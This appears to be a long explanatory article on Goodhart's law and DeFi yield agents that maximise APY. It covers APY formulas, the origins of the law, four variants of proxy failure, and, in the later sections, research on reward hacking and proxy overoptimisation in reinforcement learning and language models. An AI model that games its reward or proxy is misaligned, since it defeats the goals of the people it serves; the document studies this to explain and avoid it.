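# Goodhart's law and yield-seeking agents: how maximising APY can defeat the investor's goal

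## What a yield-seeking agent does and what APY measures

A yield agent is a program that moves a person's money between investments in search of a higher return. Yield agents are common in decentralised finance (DeFi), where people lend, trade and save through programs on a blockchain ("smart contracts") instead of through a bank. They usually try to maximise annual percentage yield (APY), the rate of return over one year with compounding included. The owner of the money mostly cares about how much they can take out later and how likely they are to lose some of it. APY is a proxy for that goal, a measurable quantity that the agent maximises instead. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become a less reliable measure of the goal once someone uses it as a target.

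### One cycle of the agent

In this example, a user has $10,000 in a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, here one US dollar. The user tells an agent to get the best yield on the money. The figures are made up, but the steps are typical.

The agent first reads the current rates on a list of lending pools. A lending pool is a contract in which depositors supply an asset, borrowers take it against collateral, and the depositors earn most of the interest that the borrowers pay. Suppose pool A pays 4.1%, pool B, where the money is now, pays 5.0%, and pool C pays 7.8%. A crude agent ranks the pools by rate and moves the money to C at once, while a more careful one first compares the gain with the cost of moving. An extra 2.8 percentage points on $10,000 is worth about 77 cents a day, so a move that costs $12 in network fees and trading losses pays for itself after 16 days. If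 the agent goes ahead, it signs the transactions to withdraw the money from B and deposit it in C, and pays the fees. It then waits, perhaps an hour or a day, and reads the rates again.

Suppose C's rate drops back to 5.0% after a week. The user has earned an extra $5.37 and spent $12 to get it. The program worked as designed, but its cycle has no step for finding out why C was paying more. C might have had a brief rush of borrowers, run a promotion, or taken collateral that other lenders would not accept.

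That last possibility depends on how the pool's contract values a borrower's collateral. It uses prices from an oracle, an outside source of asset prices. If the oracle's price is too high, borrowers can take out more than their collateral would sell for, leaving depositors with the shortfall.

Instead of dealing with a pool directly, many depositors put their money in a vault, a contract that pools deposits and spreads them over several investments. Mancino and Pennella (2026) explain in *A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults* that a deposit of *d* dollars buys *d* × *S* / *A* shares, where *S* is the number of existing shares and *A* is the value of the assets the vault reports. A vault that reports $1,050,000 against a million shares therefore has a share price of $1.05. The price rises when the investments earn and falls when they lose, although Mancino and Pennella note that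 it can temporarily differ from the true value of the holdings when reports come late. A firm called the curator chooses which markets the vault may use and sets its limits, and a person or a program decides how much money goes where within those limits. A yield agent can therefore choose between vaults for a single user or move everybody's pooled money inside one.

### Rules, optimisers and language models

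The word "agent" covers different kinds of software. Much of it follows fixed rules, such as moving money from B to C once C has paid at least one percentage point more than B for six hours. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the program will do. A numerical optimiser instead solves a small mathematical problem, such as how to split $10 million across five pools to earn the most total interest, given that each pool's rate falls as money comes in.

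Mancino and Pennella sort vault strategies along similar lines. Static strategies deploy the money once and hold. Rule-based strategies react to conditions that anyone can observe on the blockchain. Adaptive strategies adjust to signals such as volatility and often need computation off the blockchain. Discretionary strategies let an operator make choices within set limits. None of these strategies requires AI in the current sense. In their January 2026 catalogue of 22 vault systems, control lies with token-holder votes, strategists, outside managers and curators, among others, and no entry lists a language model.

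A language-model agent takes its instructions in plain words. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey with market data up to September 2026, describes the typical design, in which a language model does the reasoning, with planning and memory around it, and reaches the blockchain through a standard interface for tools. Shen, Zhang and colleagues classified 855 crypto projects, 185 of them as agents for autonomous trading and portfolio management. They relied on category labels and project descriptions, so the count is a fair guide to what projects offer but a poor guide to how much money language models move.

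These agents also differ in how much they may do alone. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes a range from read-only analysis, through preparing and simulating transactions, to signing them without a human. The paper also describes a mismatch between language models, which can give different outputs for the same input, and blockchain transactions, which nobody can reverse once they are finalised.

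If a yield agent follows a fixed rule, its proxy for the investor's goal is written in the code, where a critic can see it and object. When the agent is a language model, the proxy depends on how the model interprets "best yield". It may ask the user about risk and dates, or it may sort a table by APY, and it may do something different tomorrow.

### APR and APY

Interest rates come in two common forms. The annual percentage rate, or APR, as DeFi sites use the term, is the simple rate: the return per period times the number of periods in a year. (In American consumer lending the same letters have a legal meaning that takes in some fees.) APY adds the interest on interest. With *n* compounding periods a year,

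APY = (1 + APR / *n*)^*n* − 1

An APR of 10% compounded daily gives an APY of (1 + 0.10/365)^365 − 1, or 10.52%. On $10,000, compounding adds about $52 a year.

The United States has a standard version for bank deposits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes it in Regulation DD, the rule on what banks must disclose about deposit accounts. The CFPB's *Appendix A to Part 1030* gives the general formula:

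APY = 100 × [(1 + Interest / Principal)^(365 / Days in term) − 1]

For example, a six-month certificate of deposit that pays $30.37 on $1,000 over 182 days has an APY of 6.18%. The exponent in the APY formula scales the return over any period to what a year of identical periods would produce.

When APY is calculated from a short enough period, nearly all of the figure is extrapolated. A gain of 0.1% in one day gives an APY of 1.001^365 − 1, or about 44%, compared with a simple annual rate of 36.5%. The arithmetic is correct, but a user who invested $10,000 has made only $10. The other $4,400 or so arrives only if the investment repeats that gain on each of the next 364 days. Small changes in the daily gain also have a large effect on APY. A gain of 0.2% annualises to 107%. A ranking by APY over short windows will therefore place many investments near the top because they had a lucky day.

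Regulation DD limits this for bank accounts by setting the assumptions banks must use. They must assume that all the money stays on deposit for the whole term. For a variable-rate account, they must also assume that the opening day's rate holds for the year, which overstates the yield if rates fall. The rule is stricter for introductory offers, where banks must blend the introductory rate with the rate that follows. In the CFPB's example, an account pays 7% for the first 91 days and would otherwise pay 5%, so the bank must quote 5.65%. Annualising only the opening 7% would have given 7.25%. Banks must also leave out earnings that depend on uncertain events.

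Banks also calculate a backward-looking figure for periodic statements, "annual percentage yield earned", from the interest they actually paid and the average daily balance. For example, interest of $5.25 on an average daily balance of $1,000 over 30 days gives 6.58%.

All of this applies to deposit accounts, but the operator of a DeFi site can annualise the past hour or the past week, and can include rewards whose eventual value nobody knows. Two sites can therefore show different APYs for the same pool at the same time without either making an arithmetic error.

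### What the user wants from the money

The user's goal, in the sense that matters here, is withdrawable wealth at a chosen date, after costs and losses, at a risk the user accepts. One way to write it down is to let *W* be the amount the user can take out on that date. The aim is then to

maximise E[*W*] subject to P(*W* < *L*) ≤ *ε*

where E[*W*] is the average outcome, *L* is an amount the user does not want to fall below, and *ε* is the chance of falling below it that they will put up with. Other ways of writing the risk limit would do as well. The realised net return is what the user has gained, as a share of what they put in, once the money is out.

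APY doesn't include the user's date, floor or accepted risk. Someone who needs the $10,000 for a house deposit in March sees the same 7.8% as someone saving it for ten years, though it may be a good offer for only one of them.

APY is still a good proxy for ordinary savings accounts. If two insured accounts have the same terms, the one with the higher APY will almost always leave the saver with more money. This works because the regulator fixes the formula, deposit insurance covers the principal up to a limit, and the saver can withdraw the cash. Without those safeguards, a higher APY can reflect other differences, such as a different formula, more risk to the principal, or restrictions on withdrawals.

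### From the quoted APY to the realised net return

A quoted APY measures a pool's rate at one moment or over a recent period, but the user earns whatever the pool pays afterwards. That may be more than the quoted rate, though an agent that always moves to the highest current rate will tend to enter pools when their rates are unusually high.

Many protocols pay depositors extra yield in the protocol's own token. The site converts these tokens at today's price and adds them to the APY, but the user gets the price on the day they sell. Mancino and Pennella warn that handing out tokens can push advertised APYs to unsustainable levels, which fall once the handouts slow down.

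The agent's own deposit changes the rate too. Suppose borrowers pay $80,000 a year in interest to a pool with $1 million of deposits, so depositors earn 8%. If another $1 million is deposited, the same interest is split across twice the deposits and the rate falls to 4%. In practice it falls further, because most pools charge borrowers a lower rate when more money is idle. Someone with $10,000 can ignore this effect, but it matters for a vault with tens of millions, or for ten thousand small users whose agents all use the same ranking.

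The agent pays a network fee every time it moves funds, and if the move involves a trade, it also incurs slippage, the gap between the price it expected and the price it got. Vaults also charge a performance fee, which Mancino and Pennella say is typically 5–20% of gains. They put the usual yield of stablecoin strategies that profit from differences between rates at 1–5%, so network fees alone can take much of the profit.

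The user may not be able to withdraw when they need the money, for example to buy a house, however much the balance has earned on paper. A pool's utilisation is the share of its funds that borrowers currently hold. If depositors have supplied $10 million and borrowers hold $9.5 million, utilisation is 95% and depositors can withdraw only $500,000 until somebody repays or new deposits come in. Some vaults also queue withdrawals or impose a lock-up.

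Finally, the user can lose the principal. In March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending protocol. That same month, USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, fell below its intended value of one dollar. APY does not account for the chance of either event. If an investment has an APY of 8% and a 1% chance of losing everything in a year, the user's expected return is about 7%.

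These gaps add up quickly even when each is modest. Suppose a user deposits $10,000 for 90 days in a vault with a quoted APY of 12%, of which 4 percentage points come from interest and 8 from reward tokens. The token's price halves before the agent sells it, the vault charges a fee of 10% of the gains, entering and exiting costs $30, and the stablecoin trades at 99 cents on the last day.

| After allowing for | Gain after 90 days | Annualised |
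|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the quoted APY) | $283 | 12.0% |
| The fall in the reward token | $190 | 7.9% |
| The performance fee and the cost of moving | $141 | 5.8% |
| The stablecoin at 99 cents | $40 | 1.6% |

An insured account at 4% would have beaten this, with $97, but an agent that ranks by quoted APY would have chosen the vault.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in the late 1960s. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), his memoir of that career, describes the law's origin. The Bank wanted to know whether it could predict how much money people and firms would hold at a given level of income and interest rates. Goodhart's estimates, published in 1970, suggested that it could. The relationship looked stable for both M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that includes interest-bearing deposits.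 The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure and used the findings as one argument for scrapping its direct controls on bank credit in 1971. If the relationship held, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone.

Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 had broken down. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they bid so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back. Each such loan added to £M3 without funding any spending. M1 behaved much as before. Goodhart noticed that similar estimates went wrong in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

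Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote to Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted in 1984), written for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The paper is about Britain's troubled experience with the new system. Goodhart (2006) says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The version in the memoir is blunter. It is about governments and omits "tend to".

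The British episode is only suggestive evidence. Critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy for the surge in £M3, and Goodhart's account of competition between banks is one economist's interpretation of a messy few years. The pattern across countries is stronger evidence.

The best-known wording came more than twenty years later, in Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was sharpening a line that Keith Hoskin had written the year before. Her example was degree results. As people come to expect students to get an upper second, the grade reveals less about each student. This wording is easier to remember but overstated, because APY remains a good measure of insured savings accounts even when savers aim for it.

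An error in measuring APY does not always change which pool an agent chooses. Suppose a site overstates the APY of every pool by exactly one percentage point. Its users will be disappointed, but an agent that ranks pools by those figures will pick the same one it would have picked from the correct figures. Goodhart's law is therefore not just a complaint about bad measurement that better measurement would cure.

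An agent can hurt its user even when every APY on a site is exactly what the pool paid yesterday. The agent's own deposit may push the rate down. Operators who know that agents sort by APY can hand out reward tokens for a few days to reach the top of the list. An agent that picks the highest APY from a thousand pools is also far more likely than one picking at random to choose a pool whose rate is high for a bad reason, such as collateral that nobody else will lend against. The agent relies on a link between a high APY and a good outcome for the user, and that link can weaken when somebody acts on the figure.

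The same was true of £M3. A deposit that came from a round trip was a real deposit, and statisticians were right to count it. But people's reasons for making deposits changed after the Bank changed its policy. Goodhart connects his law to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy.

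How much damage this does depends partly on how hard the agent searches, which is called its optimisation pressure. A program that compares hundreds of pools every hour, and can move all the money each time, exerts far more pressure than a saver who compares two accounts once a year. Later writers have sorted the ways this pressure causes damage into four variants of the law.

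## Four ways a stated yield can part from the user's goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the usual classification of these failures in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine someone who cannot act directly on a goal *G* and so accepts only options that score above some threshold on a proxy *M*. For a yield agent, *M* is the quoted APY and *G* is the realised net return. The harder the agent searches, the higher the threshold. They call it a Goodhart effect when this selection makes the statistical link between *M* and *G* collapse. They name four variants after the cause: regressional (luck in the proxy), extremal (unusual conditions where the proxy is very high), causal (the selector's own actions) and adversarial (the actions of people with other goals).

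### Regressional: the top quote is partly luck

In this invented example, an agent compares 20 pools. Their true returns over the coming year are normally distributed, with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each quote equals the pool's true return plus normally distributed noise, which is independent of the true return and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. No quote is biased, so a user who picked a pool at random would, on average, earn the quoted return.

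The variances of independent quantities add, so the quotes have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 points. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best quote therefore averages 4 + 1.87 × 2.24, or about 8.2%.

The user gets much less than that. For normal variables, the expected true return behind a quote of *q* per cent is

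E[*G* | *q*] = 4 + [1 / (1 + 4)] × (*q* − 4)

where the fraction is the variance of the true returns divided by the variance of the quotes. Only a fifth of the amount by which a quote exceeds the average is real. The best quote is about 4.2 points above average, so the chosen pool delivers roughly 4 + 0.8, or 4.8%. The other 3.3 points were luck.

The user will be disappointed, but the agent still made the right choice. A random pool would have delivered 4.0%. Even an agent that knew every true return could only have found 5.9%. Comparing more pools raises the user's return a little and the disappointment a lot:

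| Quotes compared | Average best quote | Average return of the chosen pool | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 4.00% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 6.60% | 4.52% | 2.08 |
| 20 | 8.18% | 4.84% | 3.34 |
| 100 | 9.61% | 5.12% | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 11.25% | 5.45% | 5.80 |

Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which gave it that name, showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to get less than that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, all the options have the same true value, so any excess in the highest estimate is luck. That excess averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten.

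Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not need normal distributions. The chosen option has the highest estimate, but its true value is no higher than that of the truly best option. The overestimate on the chosen option is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because luck then decides fewer of the choices. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 they first printed. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share their errors, as on the site that overstates every pool's yield by one point.

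Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, as the formula above does. If every quote is equally noisy, the ranking stays the same and the agent picks the same pool, but shrinking can still change whether the move is worth making. Suppose the user's $10,000 is already in a pool that reliably earns 4.5%. Going by the best quote, moving would earn about $91 more over 90 days. Going by the shrunken estimate, it would earn about $8 more, which is less than the $12 cost of moving in the earlier example.

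Shrinking can also reverse the ranking when some quotes are noisier than others. Suppose one pool quotes 7% from a 30-day average whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and another quotes 9% from a single day, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The estimates become 6.4% for the first pool and 4.5% for the second. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, draws a related distinction between finding the best option and estimating what the winner is worth. The right correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants to do.

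The top quote in the example still beats a random pool, but this depends on the normal distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same fraction for normal variables. Their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the noise, though the formula above holds either way. They also construct a case in which the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are fairly common, and large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. In that case, the expected goal falls towards zero as the threshold on the proxy rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that if the errors have a power-law tail that is heavier than the goal's, the highest proxy values can go with lower values of the goal. Quotes annualised from a single lucky day look more like these heavy-tailed cases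 than like the example with normal variables.

### Extremal: ordinary rates are a poor guide to very high ones

So far a higher quote has been good news, if only slightly. Now suppose that a pool's expected loss over a year, from bad debts, hacks and so on, is 4*q*², where *q* is the quoted rate written as a fraction. The formula is invented, but it captures the idea that danger grows faster than the rate. The expected net return is then

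*q* − 4*q*²

At a quote of 5%, the expected loss is 1 percentage point. The net return peaks at 6.25% when the quote *q* is 12.5%, where the slope, 1 − 8*q*, is zero. At 25%, the expected loss equals the yield, and at 30% the user should expect to lose 6%.

A designer who had only seen ordinary pools would not find this out. If the designer draws a straight line through the results at 3% and 6%, the line fits well in between. At 4.5% it is wrong by less than a tenth of a point. Further up it is badly wrong:

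| Quoted rate | Expected loss | Net return | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.36% | 2.64% | 2.64% |
| 6% | 1.44% | 4.56% | 4.56% |
| 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 8.72% |
| 25% | 25% | 0% | 16.72% |
| 30% | 36% | −6% | 19.92% |

An agent that maximises the forecast picks the bottom row. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency". The designer's rule was too simple, but its error was too small to notice until the agent selected an option where the error is large.

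They separate this from a "change in regime", in which the process behind the numbers changes beyond some point. Their example is an anemometer that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In lending, borrowers with good collateral and several offers set the rate in an ordinary pool, while a borrower who agrees to pay 30% has often run out of other lenders. More data on ordinary pools would help the designer fit a better curve, but it would not show that the borrowers at extreme rates are of a different sort. Data on the extreme pools may mislead too, because pools that failed tend to drop off the lists of current rates.

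*DeFi Yield Aggregators* (Kitzler and Zarinehbaf Asadi, 2026) gives examples of ordinary yields from two large automated services, Yearn and Cian, between May 2024 and May 2025. Yearn's vault for the stablecoin USDC earned 5.41% over the year. Cian's vault for stETH, a token that represents ether locked up to help run Ethereum, earned 4.22% and carried more risk. Both yields are at the low end of the invented curve, and even there the higher yield did not come with the higher risk. The comparison is loose, though, because one vault earns dollars and the other earns ether.

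*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It recommends Bayesian adjustment for the regressional variant and regards the extremal one as harder to anticipate, because the trouble begins with a sharp change. The two invented examples illustrate this. For a quoted yield of 30%, the shrinkage formula in the first example gives an estimate of 9.2%, which sounds cautious, but under the formula in the second example the user loses 6%.

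Manheim is more hopeful in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, which classes both variants as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid. A designer could tell the agent to ignore everything above 12.5%, but that figure came from a formula that nobody has for real pools.

### Causal: moving the money changes the rate

A high APY is often a sign that a pool is short of funds. The rate rises when borrowers have taken nearly all of the pool's money, so an agent that deposits to collect the high rate eases the shortage and lowers the rate. In the earlier example, a second $1 million halved the yield. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to siting windmills by measured wind speed, where enough windmills in one area slow the wind. They point out that this can happen even when the selector understands the system perfectly, because acting on the measurement changes what was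 measured.

Unlike the first two variants, this one depends on the amount of money invested. Someone who puts $10,000 into a $500 million pool has almost no effect on its rate, but a vault that puts in $50 million would change the rate it earns.

A shortage of funds can also be a sign of distress. In the earlier pool, borrowers hold $9.5 million of the $10 million in deposits. Suppose the rate is high because depositors who doubt the collateral have been leaving. An agent sees the rate and deposits $2 million, which raises the pool's idle cash to $2.5 million. The remaining sceptics promptly withdraw all of that cash. Borrowers now hold all $9.5 million of the remaining deposits, so the agent cannot withdraw its $2 million, even though its dashboard probably shows a higher APY than ever.

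The agent could also push the proxy up directly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. Similarly, a yield agent's developer could switch the display from a 30-day average to the best recent hour. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions on something between the goal and the measure. In a lending pool, demand from borrowers raises utilisation, which raises the rate. An agent with permission to borrow could raise utilisation itself by borrowing from the pool it lends to. The quoted rate would go up, but the user would be paying part of the interest to themselves. British borrowers in the early 1970s did something similar when they put their loans back on deposit and inflated £M3.

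### Adversarial: issuers learn what the agents sort by

Manheim and Garrabrant call the party that relies on the proxy the "regulator" and the party that responds to it the "agent". These labels are confusing in DeFi because the yield agent acts for the user, which puts it on the regulator's side. The responding party is the pool's operator or token issuer, who wants deposits.

A pool operator's cheapest response is to raise the displayed APY. Suppose a pool holds $5 million and pays 4% from interest. Its operator adds reward tokens worth another 10% a year at today's price, and the site displays 14%. The rewards come to about $9,600 a week, paid in tokens that the operator may have created for almost nothing. If another $15 million arrives, keeping the bonus at 10% costs four times as much, but by then the operator has the deposits. Some investment products for households similarly advertise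 a headline rate that the buyer may never receive. The displayed figures are accurate, rewards are an ordinary way to launch a new pool, and some depositors do well out of them. But an agent that sorts by APY is now ranking pools partly by how badly their operators want deposits.

In this example the operator acts on their own initiative. Manheim and Garrabrant separately treat the case in which the regulator creates the incentive, which they call the cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Performance fees can have the same effect. A vault might pay its curator a tenth of the gains to make the curator care about returns. But the curator bears no share of the losses, and can raise the expected fee by allowing riskier collateral.

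Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, formally model this contest for loans. A lender predicts the probability of repayment from *a* + *bx*, where *x* is some figure about the borrower, such as the ratio of a firm's assets to its debts. The lender estimates *a* and *b* from past borrowers, who had no reason to inflate their figures because nobody was scoring them. Once the lender announces the formula, new borrowers can, at some cost to themselves, report a higher *x* than they really have to get a better score and a lower interest rate.

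If *x* never predicted repayment (*b* = 0), nothing changes, because borrowers have no reason to inflate it. If it did, the old formula becomes too optimistic, and a lender who re-estimates it on the new borrowers finds that *a*, *b* or both have fallen. Borrowers with weak true figures have the most to gain, so they inflate theirs the most. In any stable outcome of the model, the lender still gives the reported figure some weight, because if the lender ignored it, borrowers would stop inflating it and it would become informative again.

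The mathematics for one special case is simple. If every borrower inflates *x* by the same amount *δ*, the lender can subtract *bδ* from the intercept:

(*a* − *bδ*) + *b*(*x* + *δ*) = *a* + *bx*

With *b* = 0.25 and *δ* = 0.2, lowering *a* by 0.05 restores the original accuracy. Predictions get worse only when borrowers inflate *x* by different amounts. Gamba and Hennessy find cases where the lender does best by giving *x* more weight than it warrants, so that everybody inflates it and the correction works.

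Something similar should hold for pools. If every operator added three percentage points of rewards, an agent could subtract three points and rank the pools as before. The harm comes when only some operators add rewards, and judging by the model, these will often be the ones whose pools have little else to offer. The parallel has limits. Gamba and Hennessy's results come from theory and simulation, not data on actual borrowers. Their lender also sees who defaults and can re-estimate the formula on each new group, while a yield agent may wait years for a pool to fail. And an inflated credit figure gives the lender nothing, whereas a reward token can be worth something to a user who sells it in time.

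### Telling the variants apart in a single pool

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and a single pool can have all of them. Suppose a pool quotes 26%. Of that, 5 percentage points come from steady borrowers, 3 from an unusually busy day, 8 from a shortage of funds after worried depositors withdrew, and 10 from reward tokens.

Averaging the rate over a month removes most of the busy day's effect, but not the effect of rewards that last all month. Leaving out the rewards brings the figure down to about 13%. Calculating the rate as it would be after the agent's own deposit might remove most of the 8 points due to scarcity. An agent that made all three corrections would get a rate near 5% and would probably deposit elsewhere, without having checked the collateral that frightened the other depositors. If the steady borrowers had been paying 12%, it might well have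 deposited here without checking the collateral.

A remedy for one variant can also worsen another. If agents become known for ignoring quotes above 12.5%, operators will offer 12.4%. Keeping the ranking rule secret makes this harder for operators but has no effect on noise.

The causal and regressional variants can produce similar outcomes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes experiments in which language models optimise an imperfect score of their answers. The paper notes that the causal variant would behave much like the regressional one in its results. For example, a proxy might learn to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and optimising it would then make answers longer without making them better. Similarly, if a vault enters pools at 8% and earns 5%, noise might have inflated the 8% figure, or the vault's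 own deposits might have pushed the rates down. One way to find out is to keep tracking pools that ranked just as high but that the vault did not enter. If their rates fell by as much, the cause was probably noise. If their rates held up, the vault's deposits are the likelier cause.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the "adversarial" category covers too much to be useful, and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. The second complaint has some force. In the example with 20 pools, the relationship between quoted yield and value to the user did not collapse, since each extra point of quoted yield was worth a fifth of a point to the user throughout the range. Goodhart's own case, in which banks and borrowers changed their behaviour after a change in policy, is closer to the causal and adversarial variants. Manheim and Garrabrant concede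 in a footnote that their categories do not match the original discussion. The regressional variant still belongs in any account of yield agents because it is the one variant that no agent with imperfect quotes can avoid.

### Is the proxy itself the fault?

All four variants might come from a single mistake, substituting a number for what the user cares about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a similar argument against simplified metrics, under the name "value capture". Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that substitution alone explains it. Proxies always leave something out, and people use them anyway because they often cannot measure the real thing. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes the outcome worse.

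Neth's main example has two good things, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20. The goal is to maximise *x* + *y*, but the proxy measures only *x*. Neth suggests happiness and beauty as the two good things. Here, *x* is yield and *y* is how easily the investor can get the money out.

A user who starts with 3 each of *x* and *y* has a total of 6. An agent that maximises *x* gives up all of *y*, because any further cut to *y* allows a little more *x*. It ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, so the user's total falls by 1.75. The best possible total was 6.64, with 3.32 of each. But the same optimisation of the same proxy leaves a user who starts with 2 of each better off by 0.25, because their total rises from 4 to about 4.25.

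Neth's condition for harm, "Actual Balance", explains the difference. It requires that the starting position contains some of a good that the proxy ignores, and that every available position with the least possible amount of that good is worse than the start. Only the first user meets this condition. But if a rule kept *y* at 2.5 or more, the agent would stop at a total of about 6.34, and even the first user would gain. Deposit insurance sets a similar floor for savings accounts.

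The yield examples support Neth's position that a proxy can be useful. Choosing by quoted rate earned the user an extra 0.8 points in the example with 20 pools, and in the extremal example higher quotes were better up to 12.5%. The kind of harm Neth describes also requires a market where the agent can get a higher APY by giving up things APY leaves out. DeFi markets usually allow this, since anyone can open a pool that offers a higher rate in exchange for worse collateral or a longer lock-up.

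The result is less informative about any particular agent, because it concerns where optimisation ends up in the long run, not how fast it gets there. An agent limited to ten approved pools might never come near the harmful extreme. Neth also leaves out strategic behaviour, which matters a good deal here. Neth suggests that proxies may be fine "if you don't optimize too hard", but a user who compares just two pools can still pick the one whose operator has inflated the rate.

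Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising once things get worse, but Neth admits that this is hard when the damage is delayed. The damage from chasing yield can be delayed for years. A pool with a 1% chance each year of losing everything has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a loss. During that time the user sees only the higher yield, and the first sign of trouble may be the loss of the whole deposit.

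## Theorems and experiments on optimising a proxy harder

An agent that searches harder for a high APY may only disappoint the user, or may leave them poorer. In the earlier example with normally distributed noise, comparing more pools increased the disappointment but still raised the user's return. In the example where expected losses grew faster than the rate, choosing pools that quoted above a certain rate cost the user money. Several theorems describe when each outcome occurs.

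Most of the theorems and experiments come from research on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. The program's policy is its rule for what to do in each situation. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designer wants, and researchers call it reward hacking when a program raises the reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. None of the theorems is about yield, so the pool examples here are illustrations with invented figures.

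### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent that optimises a proxy for what a person wants. In their model, the person wants more of every attribute of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

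They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. While any of an omitted attribute is left, the agent can trade a little of it for more yield, which is also why the agent in Neth's example gave up all ease of withdrawal.

That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. A further theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or is harder to obtain, than the last. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

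In Neth's example, a floor limits the user's loss. Ease of withdrawal (*y*) cannot go below zero, so the user still ends with a total of 4.25, all of it yield. If the market also offered long lock-ups that took *y* down to −5, the agent would accept them because they would raise yield by 0.07, to 4.32. The user's total would fall to −0.68.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for solutions. If the agent must keep every omitted attribute fixed, a suitable proxy can rise only when the person gains. In Neth's example, a user who starts with 3 of each and forbids any change in *y* ends with a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. It is hard to know what to hold fixed, though, because a proxy omits many things and some of them are unknown.

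The person could instead keep revising the proxy. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the person reacts. Revision works if the agent wastes no resources, the agent changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and the proxy always consists of the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. A yield agent that can move a user's whole balance within minutes is too fast to meet the second condition unless somebody slows it down.

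### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a stronger guarantee, calling a proxy "unhackable" if no change that raises it can lower the true reward. Such a proxy may give two options the same score when their true rewards differ, but it may never rank them in the wrong order.

Here is a case with three pools:

| Pool | Quoted yield | Net return |
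|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 4% |
| C | 5% | 1% |

If the agent must put all the money in one pool, the quoted yields are unhackable, because any pool with a higher quoted yield than another also has a higher net return. But an agent that can split the money could move from 100% in B to 20% in A and 80% in C, which raises the quoted yield from 5.0% to 5.2% and lowers the net return from 4.0% to 1.8%.

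Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant and so ranks nothing. This is because the value of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of the values of its parts. If the proxy ties B with C but the true reward ranks B higher, the agent can swap B for C without changing its proxy score. Mixing in a small amount of A, which the proxy ranks higher, then raises the proxy score while leaving the true reward lower than before the swap. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not help, because those policies still form a continuous range.

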